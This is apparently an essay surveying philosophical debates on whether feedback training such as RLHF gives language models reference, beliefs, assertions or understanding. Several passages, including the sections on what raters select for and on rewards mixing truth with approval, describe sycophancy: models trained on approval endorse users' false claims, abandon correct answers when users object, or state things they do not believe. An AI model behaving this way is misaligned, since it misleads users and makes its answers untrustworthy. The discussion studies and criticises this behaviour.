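3. Training on preferences for factual accuracy selects states that help to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
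4. Such a model can therefore have states that refer to things in the world, and the outputs that these states cause refer to them too.

The first step requires more than information because information is everywhere. Smoke carries information about fire, but unlike a representation, it can't be mistaken. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and certain drawings make them fire where there is no edge. We count that as an error, and teleosemantics uses function to explain why. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though nobody designed it to pump. Likewise, evolution selected the neurons for detecting edges, so firing without an edge is a failure.

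The connection in the second step is indirect, but so are many of people's connections to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony. The connection is limited to what the text covers, so it can't include a birthday that the corpus gives no clue to.

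Feedback comes in at the third step. Next-token training retains a state if it helps to predict tokens, so its standard of success lies within language. To show how feedback differs, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose between pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth and less falsehood. Developers then train the model on these choices with DPO. Suppose an internal state leads the model to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. Training strengthens that state because Canberra is the capital. If Australia had moved its capital to Sydney, the judges would have chosen differently and training would have strengthened a different state.

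This kind of selection can work by preserving states the model already has. In a later post about the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states that help produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. The argument can therefore hold despite the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good answers more frequent.

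Reference also doesn't require the model to be very accurate. A model that hallucinates can still have states that refer, because a state has to be about Canberra before it can be wrong about Canberra. So a rise in accuracy after RLHF doesn't prove that a model's states refer to the world, nor is a modest rise evidence that they don't. Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

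### What raters select for

Real raters differ from the judges in the example. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to tuning that makes factual accuracy an explicit criterion, and to subjects where developers have emphasised it. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing the training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that helpfulness depends on the world too, because advice is helpful only if it works. But a rater comparing two answers on a screen rarely finds out whether the advice worked.

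The argument has an awkward consequence when raters reward agreement. Suppose a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital. One of the model's states carries information about the capital, and another carries information about what the user believes. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, training strengthens the second state's influence and gives it the function of tracking the user's opinion. The model is still connected to the world, because the user's opinion is part of the world, but the state is doing what training selected it to do when the model endorses the user's mistake.

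A similar difficulty arises even if raters care only about truth. They can choose only what they believe to be true, so training might select states that track the facts or states that track the raters' beliefs. Philosophers have long argued over a parallel case, in which a frog snaps at flies but also at small pellets that look like flies. Its detector might represent flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided, because they think a theory of content should serve scientific explanation and needn't settle every metaphysical puzzle.

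For language models, however, the choice of description affects what we should expect. A model whose states track raters' beliefs will repeat the raters' misconceptions, while one whose states track the facts may not. The argument from feedback is therefore most convincing for facts that raters know or look up. When raters mostly judge by appearances, how an answer looks explains its selection better than whether it is true. Replacing the raters with an answer key leaves a similar problem, because training then selects for matching the key, whether or not the key is right. Unit tests come closer to what the argument requires, because whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

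### Grounding from pretraining alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token training can sometimes make a model's internal states refer to the world without feedback. They distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may serve by doing so. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in games of Othello. Some of its states helped it do this by tracking the board, so tracking the board became their function. A state that represents a white disc as black is then wrong about the board, whatever move the network predicts.

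They offer another route through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models examples that paired colour words with numerical coordinates for the colours. The right coordinates for a new word depend on the colour it names. Some research suggests that a network carries out a kind of optimisation as it processes such a prompt. If so, the prompt might select states because they help the model succeed at a task about colours. This route is the weaker of the two, because a prompt changes none of the model's weights and may only activate states that training had already produced, without selecting any.

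If either route works, feedback isn't necessary for reference, even on the theory that seemed to give it a special role. Feedback would extend grounding to subjects where text prediction doesn't select the right states. The argument also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think supervised training on instructions might also provide grounding, since following an instruction often requires keeping track of something in the world.

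### Is feedback too small a change?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model's words have meaning. Base models were already impressive, so on this view whatever explains their abilities must have been there before RLHF. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how capable a system is and whether it refers to anything are separate questions. Edge detectors in an animal's visual cortex refer to edges even though what they do is simple, and a complex system might produce impressive text without referring to anything. A short period of training can therefore introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little skill.

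The reply answers the objection as stated, because a small change can determine what something is, as when a signature turns a draft into a contract. But the reply also makes reference less important to anyone who wants accurate answers, since a model could gain reference without answering any more questions correctly.

Grindrod's own view doesn't require feedback. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) proposes applying theories of how words get their meaning instead of theories of how thoughts do. Words belong to a language that existed before any given speaker, and a model's output may be meaningful because it depends on that language. Even if we found nothing like thought in the model, its words could still be meaningful. Grindrod develops the idea using Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names and Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics,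 which assigns functions to words as well as to states of mind.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that a model's words might be about the world in this way but denies that this shows anything about minds. It reads Grindrod as saying that a model produces words by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world, and that this is enough for the words to have truth conditions. The review points out that the model might use this correspondence without intending anything by it. That seems right, since a sentence can be about Canberra even if whatever produced it didn't mean to say anything about the city. This limits what any of these theories can establish.

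### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different objection to the view that feedback is what makes a model's states refer to things. Suppose a base model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning on feedback changes none of its weights. The base model and the chatbot are then identical, but on this view only the chatbot's states refer. People upload both to a website, and others make copies, and copies of those copies, until there are thousands of identical files. The view implies that some of these files refer to things and others don't, which Søgaard considers absurd.

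The starting point isn't far-fetched, because under GRPO the reward changes nothing on a question that the model always answers correctly, since no answer beats the group's average. Defenders of the argument from feedback could then say that the two models don't differ, because training that changes nothing hasn't selected anything. Søgaard anticipates this kind of reply and argues that if the amount of influence matters, a difference in the hundredth decimal place of one weight could separate a model that refers from one that doesn't. His objection is less damaging than it sounds, because functions might emerge gradually, as presumably happened with frogs, where there was no first frog whose detector suddenly acquired the function of finding flies.

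Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two related cases and accept much of what Søgaard finds absurd:

- In "Swamp LLM", a network starts with random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model. It has never trained on anything, so none of its states refers to anything, although a little fine-tuning would soon change that.
- In "Lucky Pre-Training", a model has only had next-token training but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also went through feedback. It has whatever reference next-token training can provide. The states that feedback would have grounded remain ungrounded.

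Some properties do depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same ink and paper as a genuine note but isn't legal tender, because it came from the wrong press. The copies are also less of a problem than Søgaard suggests. A copied chatbot has its weights because the original had them, so it can inherit the original's history, much as a frog inherits a detector that it didn't evolve itself.

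The more serious problem is that if two identical networks' states differ in what they refer to, the difference can't help predict what the networks do. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a network's states. Identical networks respond in the same way to every intervention. A difference in reference can still explain how the states came to be there and why some outputs count as mistakes. Anyone who wants reference to explain what a model does next will prefer a theory that bases reference on the model as it is now.

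### The world or appropriate language?

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes the word "model" literally and compares language models with maps and scientific models. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, so what a model represents can't depend on its users' intentions alone. Resemblance doesn't settle what language models represent either, because their weights combine grammar with facts, anecdotes and habits of style, and fine-tuning adds deliberate biases towards the role of a helpful assistant.

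Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions, which its makers define. On this view, when a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", as it may, the output represents the English word "planet", which might itself represent a kind of astronomical object. Taking the output as a direct statement about Venus would be a misuse, like navigating Brussels with a map of Lisbon. Feedback would then help define what counts as appropriate. Training for accuracy would make true sentences more typical of the class, but the model still wouldn't represent the world.

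One of Ruyant's reasons is that models work with tokens, which often aren't meaningful units. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Ruyant argues that such tokens can't represent the world directly, because parts of words don't stand for parts of things. But the letters of "Canberra" don't stand for districts of the city either, and the written word still refers to it. Words made up of tokens could likewise refer even if the individual tokens don't.

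Ruyant's larger conclusion conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view less than it first appears to. Ruyant asks what a whole model represents for its users, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states represent. A chatbot could be a model of appropriate text and also have states that track where cities are, because appropriate text about cities depends on where they are.

### Do only organisms have grounding?

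Cojocariu (2023) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the dispute wrongly starts by looking for grounding in language. A cat stalking a mouse is already connected to the mouse without words. A child has met and touched cats, and perhaps been scratched by them, before learning the word "cat", and the word attaches to that experience. A language model learns how people use the word without ever encountering a cat. On this view, no amount of text or images can replace such encounters, because they have to happen to a creature that has something at stake.

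Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics works for the frog because the world does the selecting, the standard is the frog's own survival, and the detector's purpose is to help the frog cope with its surroundings. In RLHF, text takes the place of the world, and raters, who have their own connection to what the text describes, set the standard. A rater judges an answer by what she believes, but the model receives only a score for its text. The model therefore "borrows" the raters' connection to the world without acquiring its own.

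The description of RLHF is accurate, but whether borrowing is a defect depends on the theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that a model's link to the world runs through people, as our own link to uranium does. They can argue that the facts need only have affected which states survived, even if they did so through a rater's judgement. Cojocariu's best answer is that people who learn about uranium from others have directly encountered many other things, while a language model has directly encountered nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their blog post that depending completely on other people's contact with the world makes models substantially different from the biological case, but they don't think it rules out reference.

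Cojocariu also gives the example of a photograph of a cat. It preserves the cat's shape and colours, and light from the cat produced it, but he says nobody would claim that it refers to the cat. This is a good argument that resemblance is not enough for reference. It is weaker against the argument from feedback, which adds a history of selection and a use for the information.

In the other comparison, settlers take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes with their surroundings. "Outside" comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and "heavy" shifts because gravity is weaker. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' text. Cojocariu calls it a map of Earth carried to Mars, but a map of Earth still represents Earth. The example shows that a model's information can be out of date or about the wrong place, which would also be true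 of a person who had just arrived on Mars and not yet seen it.

The claim that training always works through text is harder to defend for some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, whose training combines language with images, the state of the robot's body and records of its movements. Training then retains the model's internal states partly because they help the robot act successfully, so the world affects which states are selected much more directly than in RLHF. Cojocariu could still object that a robot has nothing at stake, but having something at stake is a requirement about life or experience rather than selection.

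A reader commenting on the blog post asks how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, whose states engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. On the selection account, the model may differ only in being more complex. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they think that even very simple systems can have states that refer, but it will seem a weakness to anyone who hoped that reference would distinguish minds from other things.

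### Learning concepts from conversation

Patrick Butlin proposed another route for chatbots in 2021, in *Sharing our concepts with machines*. He starts from the idea that the people around us partly determine what our concepts are about. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because she uses the word as others do and would accept correction from someone who knows trees. According to Søgaard, Butlin thinks chatbots could share our concepts because they would depend heavily on the people they talk to for information about particular parts of the world.

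Søgaard lists three conditions that Butlin sets. The system must defer to experts, so that it stops applying "fish" to whales if it learns that biologists don't. It must treat different uses of a word as about the same thing without a further reason to connect them. And its use of the concept must vary with the thing itself. Søgaard argues that base models can meet all three conditions. Writers can serve as the experts, and if they repeatedly write that whales aren't fish, a base model trained on their text will learn to write that too.

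Deference to experts may be harder for chatbots, because post-trained models often abandon a correct answer when any user objects, whether or not that user is an expert. Raters also differ from ordinary conversation partners, since they give the model a ranking without an explanation. The ordinary text that people write for one another may therefore satisfy Butlin's first condition better than feedback does.

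### Reference without feedback

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that the history of words could make a model's output refer to things in the world. The idea goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke: people give something a name, others pick the name up from them, and each later use refers to the same thing because it belongs to the same chain. A speaker who believes that Canberra is in New Zealand is still talking about Canberra and is wrong about it. If a language model counts as a link in the chain, its word "Canberra" refers to the city too, whether or not the model was trained with RLHF.

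Søgaard objects that a pure history view is too permissive. A network might train on a huge corpus and learn only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. It would still have a causal connection to everything the corpus mentions, so on this view it should count as connected to the world as well as any other network. Søgaard also imagines two models that train on the same sentence about Benny slamming a door. One learns to connect "slams" with "door" and the other connects "Benny" with "door". Their histories are the same, but only the first has learned something useful about "door".

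These examples are better objections to a theory of understanding than to a theory of reference. The chain was meant to explain how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, so we should expect it to cover models that have little information about them too. It is harder to say what it takes to join the chain. A photocopier reproduces the word "Canberra" without using it, and we can't tell from the word's history alone whether a language model is more like the photocopier or the speaker.

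Søgaard has also defended a theory based on structure. Words in a language model have positions relative to one another, and these can match relations between the things the words stand for. It is like having two maps of the same cities, one with names and the other with only dots. If the distances on the two maps agree, you can work out which dot is which city. Researchers have used the same method to build rough bilingual dictionaries, aligning the word vectors of two languages without any example translations. Others have aligned the vectors of language models with those of models trained on images.

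In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such matches are too easy to find, because with enough freedom in choosing the relations, one can find the same structure in any two collections of the same size. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so a match isn't trivial. He also cites evidence that language models use these distances to draw analogies, and that models with a better match tend to perform better.

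The alignments are good evidence that next-token training captures a lot of the world's structure. They are weaker evidence of reference, because they match a model's vectors to other representations, such as another language or a set of images, rather than to the world itself. Søgaard acknowledges this by calling the result "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to the world as we represent it. He thinks we rarely have more direct access to the world than that.

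Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth of his own:

| Position | Do base models refer? | Do chatbots refer? | What reference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | – |
| Relations between words only | No | No | – |
| Structural similarity | Yes | Yes | An internal structure that matches the world |
| Chains of communication | Yes | Yes | Links to earlier uses of words |
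| Feedback | No | Yes | Learning from people's responses |
| Combined view | Yes | Yes | Structure for some words, chains for others |

He places Bender and Koller in the first row but suspects they would accept the second, since it is hard to deny that models have learned which words are synonyms or which statements follow from others. Cojocariu also belongs in the second row, because he grants that models master relations between words but denies that they refer. Grindrod is closest to the view based on chains. Ruyant fits nowhere in the table, because his theory is about what users can treat a model as representing. In Søgaard's combined view, colour words get their reference mainly from structure and proper names from chains of communication, both of which are available before any feedback.

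The fifth row contains Butlin, along with Coelho Mollo and Millière. Søgaard cites the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, but the revised version no longer fits in that row because it allows that a base model's states may refer in limited domains such as board games.

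## Does feedback give a model beliefs, assertions or understanding?

Even if feedback gives a model internal states that refer to Canberra, the model may have no beliefs about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their blog post that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. On their theory, an edge detector in an animal's visual cortex has content, but nobody thinks it understands edges. Belief, assertion and understanding each require something more, and philosophers disagree about whether feedback can provide it.

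### Belief and the standard of truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something also believes it. They reply that people can learn things from an object that knows nothing, as when we work out from tracks in the snow which animals came past.

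They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's states represent the world, and ask what would make one of those states a belief. They answer that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A cook can imagine that she is head chef at a French restaurant without her imagining being defective just because it is false, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

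A base model's states, by contrast, help predict text. In the invented corpus where writers name Sydney as Australia's capital 30% of the time, a state that leads the model to give Sydney a probability of 30% is working correctly. This holds even if the network builds a model of the world to predict the text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the corpus better than a true one, it would be better by the standard of next-token training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a base model's states may represent the world without being beliefs about it.

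RLHF can change this because raters can reward truthfulness. Training then selects states partly because they help produce true answers, so helping to produce true answers becomes part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues say such a model's states may well be beliefs.

If they are right, a model trained for truth fails by the standard of its training when it contradicts itself, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. A base model can contradict itself without failing in this way, because it is trained to predict the text of the internet, which is full of contradictions.

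The argument doesn't require feedback. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could also make a model's states responsive to the truth, and that next-token training could be enough if developers chose the corpus for its accuracy. By the same reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen for being true should work. The argument also makes belief depend on why the developers chose the text. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. Only the first company's model would clearly have beliefs, although both models would behave identically. Theories of reference that depend on a model's history have the same awkward consequence.

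#### When the reward mixes truth with approval

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF may connect a model only to what raters believe. The connection is weaker still if raters also reward agreement. Suppose a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and a true answer earns $w$ points while an answer that agrees with the user earns $1-w$. If $w$ is 0.4, "Canberra" earns 0.4 and "Sydney" earns 0.6, so training favours "Sydney".

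A false belief, like the cook's, is supposed to be defective whatever its benefits. Truth is part of this reward, so it is arguably part of the standard for the model's states, but a state can meet that standard and still produce a false answer. A state that produces the answer "Sydney" loses 0.4 points for falsehood and gains 0.6 for agreement, so it succeeds by the standard of the total reward.

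It may be more accurate to judge the state that tracks the capital separately from the one that tracks the user's opinion. When the user expresses no opinion, only truth affects the reward, so training would keep the state that tracks the capital because it helps produce true answers. That state could count as a belief even when the model says "Sydney", in which case the model would be saying something it doesn't believe. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this, since they often gave the right answer until a user objected. But their answers alone can't show whether the networks keep the two kinds of information separate.

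A state can be a belief even if training selected it for other things besides truth. Evolution favoured human brains that helped their owners survive and have children, and getting on with others presumably helped with both, yet people have beliefs. So a reward that mixes truth with approval doesn't rule out belief, but it makes the model's answers a less reliable guide to what it believes.

This also affects how one measures a model's beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and calculating its confidence in $p$ as

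$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p)+\text{ds}(p)}$$

Here $\text{as}(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and $\text{ds}(p)$ is the same total for no. If a model gives 60% to forms of yes, 20% to forms of no and 20% to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment", its confidence is 75%.

One can calculate this number for a base model too, so a high value doesn't show that the model has a belief. Hofweber and colleagues also warn that the method fails for models that can answer contrary to what they believe. A model trained for approval may be one. If its confidence in Canberra falls from 75% to 30% after a user says "I think it's Sydney", the formula can't show whether the model's belief changed or only its answer.

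### Is a chatbot indifferent to truth?

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through a seminar doesn't. The Glasgow philosophers call bullshit "soft" if the speaker has no concern for truth, and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims.

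"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. ChatGPT is right more often than chance, but that doesn't refute the argument, because a good bluffer is often right too.

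If ChatGPT has no intentions and training for truth gives it none, that training can't rebut the charge that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. But a pocket calculator is also indifferent to truth, and it is almost always right. The Glasgow philosophers could reply that a calculator doesn't imitate a sincere speaker. That difference is fair, but it concerns how a chatbot presents its answers rather than how accurate they are.

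Training for truth is a better answer to the Glasgow philosophers if ChatGPT does have intentions. They describe its design mainly in terms of predicting the next word, but they also suggest that it might have something like intentions, because its development resembled artificial selection, which gives a system a function. If selecting a model for human-like text can give it the aim of seeming human, selecting it for true answers should be able to give it the aim of being right. By the same reasoning, selecting it for approval should give it the aim of pleasing people. This fits the *Machine Bullshit* experiment, in which a model's claims to shoppers depended less on its own estimates after RLHF.

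Several philosophers have replied to the charge. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this. Bullshitting in this sense depends on whether the model checks its answer first rather than on how accurate it is, so a well-trained model that answers straight away might still be bullshitting.

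Routledge objects in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) that bullshit needs an ulterior motive, which chatbots don't have. An actor rehearsing a play is also indifferent to whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and the fine-tuning. In the longer *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that Fisher's reply and two others address the Glasgow argument on its own terms only partly or not at all.

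Training a model on user approval is also like steering by a compass. Magnetic north is close enough to geographic north for most journeys, but the two can be far apart near the poles. Similarly, a reward for approval favours true answers on many questions, but false ones where users hold a misconception. Routledge is right that this doesn't make the model indifferent to truth on every question, but a reward for pleasing users is the closest thing in a chatbot's training to an ulterior motive.

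### What it takes to make an assertion

A sentence can be true without anyone asserting it, as when the wind blows fallen leaves into the shape of "2 + 2 = 4". In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think base models don't meet the first condition, but models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may.

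The requirement about sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. Someone who keeps asserting falsehoods loses credibility, so anyone who wants to be believed has a reason to take care. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Butlin and Viebahn accept that users can track how reliable a chatbot is. They also consider whether RLHF makes a chatbot sensitive to this, since people's judgements of its credibility shape its behaviour. But they conclude that nobody can properly sanction current chatbots.

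The timing of RLHF is one reason to agree with them. A man who gives a tourist wrong directions, and hears about it, can take more care with the next tourist. A chatbot's weights don't change when a user stops trusting it. Raters who weren't part of the conversation made the judgements that shaped those weights. Developers can later train on users' thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but the correction applies to a later version of the model.

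There are ways to describe what chatbots do without calling it assertion. *Chatting with Bots* proposes an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". Butlin and Viebahn discuss whether an AI system might make proxy assertions for people, as a press officer does for a minister. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* disputes the related idea that a chatbot's owners can take full responsibility for what it says. It argues that the commitments people make in speech hold between the particular speakers involved.

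In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat them as statements. But Mallory thinks people can still gain knowledge from these outputs, and connects this to how people learn from scientific instruments. On this view, feedback could make a chatbot more accurate, just as calibration makes a thermometer more accurate, without turning its outputs into assertions.

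### Three standards of understanding

When a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions, she usually means that the pupil can reliably add and compare them, including in new problems. By this standard, both next-token training and feedback can produce understanding. Feedback that makes a rare success common also counts as progress. We would say that a pupil had come to understand a kind of puzzle if she went from solving it occasionally to solving it nearly every time, as the ProRL model did with graph colouring.

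Understanding a subject requires competence that extends to related problems. Otherwise, a calculator would count as understanding arithmetic. This requirement limits how much understanding we can attribute to feedback, because the gains from training with checkable rewards often shrink on tasks unlike those in training.

Others care how a system gets its answers, and might require them to come from internal states that represent the subject and can be wrong about it. Othello-GPT's internal board seems to meet this standard. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, training for truth can produce such states for subjects where next-token training doesn't. Researchers would have to look inside the network to show this, since a model could also score higher on tests by guessing more often or by learning the required format. A frog's fly detector also meets the standard, which helps explain why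 Coelho Mollo and Millière don't treat meeting it as sufficient for understanding.

The philosopher John Searle set a much higher standard in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the book tells him to and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

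Now suppose the people outside mark each answer, and the man follows further rules for revising the book whenever he gets a low mark. After a million revisions his answers are more accurate, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "horse", and he wouldn't know it whether the markers cared about truth or flattery. By Searle's standard, then, no amount of feedback or next-token training can produce understanding.

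A well-known reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. People who think the whole system understands have little reason to give feedback a special role, because the room could answer fluently before anyone marked its answers.

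In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann makes an objection close to Searle's. A thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature, and he argues that more complicated causes wouldn't change that. The objection is weak against their theory of reference, which already requires more than correlation, but they can largely accept it as a point about understanding.

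The three standards lead to different answers because they measure different things. Only reliable competence directly concerns how often a model is right. A person who accepts Searle's argument can believe, without contradiction, that feedback makes a chatbot much more accurate and that the chatbot understands nothing.

### Correcting a new mistake

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks what can happen after a model makes an error, and leaves aside what the model is like inside. He grants that a model's states may refer to the world, but this doesn't show whether anything will catch a wrong answer. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it from a calibrated test, with records and later checks that could expose an error. A language model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory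 reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is false.

Reynolds says that an output is "answerable" to the facts if a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. By a system he means the model together with whatever tools, records, sensors and reviewers are in use for the task. He distinguishes two ways for a system to be answerable:

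- Derivative answerability comes from corrections made in the past. If geographers corrected their mistakes about capitals and their corrections shaped the training text, a model's answers benefit from that work.
- Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch can affect the current answer, for example through a search, a measurement or the result of running some code.

If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no access to new information would still output "Canberra" when asked for the capital. Its derivative answerability would not correct the error, because the change came after training.

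Not everything in a corpus provides derivative answerability. If a government spends years revising its propaganda to please an audience, the revisions don't bring the text closer to the facts. Past corrections help a model be right only if people made them by comparing claims with the facts and training preserved their effect.

#### Why raters and checkers differ

This is also why Reynolds treats human approval and verifiable rewards differently. Whether raters like an answer is a fact, and RLHF can make a model track that fact very closely. A sycophantic model has learned well, but about the raters rather than Australia. A proof checker or a unit test compares the output with a target that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so its corrections can strengthen a model's derivative answerability to the facts the checker or test covers.

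The difference lies in what determines the reward, so a human can act as a checker. Raters who look up a claim, run the code or see whether the advice worked give feedback about the world. A checker can also fail if its tests are incomplete or it makes the same mistakes as the model.

Reynolds uses arithmetic to show how much a checker can provide. Suppose that a model in training writes 17 × 24 = 398, when the answer is 408. He lists five conditions for "corrective control", the ability to detect and repair a new error, and a training run with a good checker can meet all of them:

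- Access to the target: the checker has the correct product.
- Detection: the comparison shows that 398 is different from 408.
- Independence: the checker does ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't repeat the network's mistake.
- Attribution: the low reward applies to this particular answer, though it doesn't show which step went wrong.
- Uptake: the algorithm changes the weights to make the mistake less likely.

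Once the developers release the model, the checker no longer checks its answers. The past corrections make mistakes rarer, but if a shopkeeper enters 17 × 24 and the model outputs 398, nothing compares that answer with the correct one, 408.

Corrective control is therefore different from reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises a model's accuracy on such sums from 90% to 99%. In 1,000 sums, its errors fall from 100 to 10, and all ten reach the user. A model that stayed at 90% but had a calculator rerun every sum could correct nearly all of its 100 errors before anyone saw them. But the calculator catches only multiplication errors. If the model misreads 24 boxes on the shopkeeper's list as 42, the calculator will multiply by 42 and the total will still be wrong.

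A model that writes out its reasoning can weakly check its arithmetic as it answers. For example, it can recompute 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 and compare the result with its first answer, though it may repeat the original mistake because it uses the same network both times. Reynolds's claim that a model which has learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether its current answer is right is therefore too strong for such models. He can allow for this weak check because his conditions come in degrees.

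If a user points out an error and the model fixes it, the correction usually lasts only for that conversation, unless the system stores it and loads it again later. Tools don't always help either, since a search may return an outdated page, part of a record, or a passage that matches the search terms but is about something else.

#### What would count against Reynolds

Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help mainly with the tasks that need it. He proposes several experiments, with results that would count against him:

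- Give a medical system a search tool and a measuring tool, then ask questions that depend on published guidelines and others that depend on a particular patient's current condition. Search should help mainly with the guidelines, and measurement mainly with the patient. If search alone helped equally with both, the distinction between these routes would be in doubt.
- Compare two checkers that are equally accurate and have the same information, one related to the model and one trained separately. The checker that less often repeats the model's errors should correct more of them. If it didn't, independence would matter less than he claims.
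- Connect a model either to a frozen copy of a record or to the live version, then change the record. Only the model with the live version should change its answer.

Reynolds admits that simpler theories predict some of the same results. On one such theory, search results and measurements are just different pieces of information, and a system does better when it has the information a question requires. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers would describe each system's routes in advance and use the description to predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks. He says that if a theory that considers only the available information predicts those results equally well, his account can't claim to be useful for prediction.

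The paper tests none of these predictions on real systems. Its simulations only check whether the proposed analysis could distinguish cases where his account has an advantage from cases where it has none.

Reynolds also predicts that RLHF will improve accuracy mostly where raters have evidence about the facts and base their judgements on it. The InstructGPT results are awkward for this prediction, because on tasks where raters had the source text, the model hallucinated more after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. But OpenAI had told those raters to put helpfulness first, so their having the text isn't enough to test the prediction.
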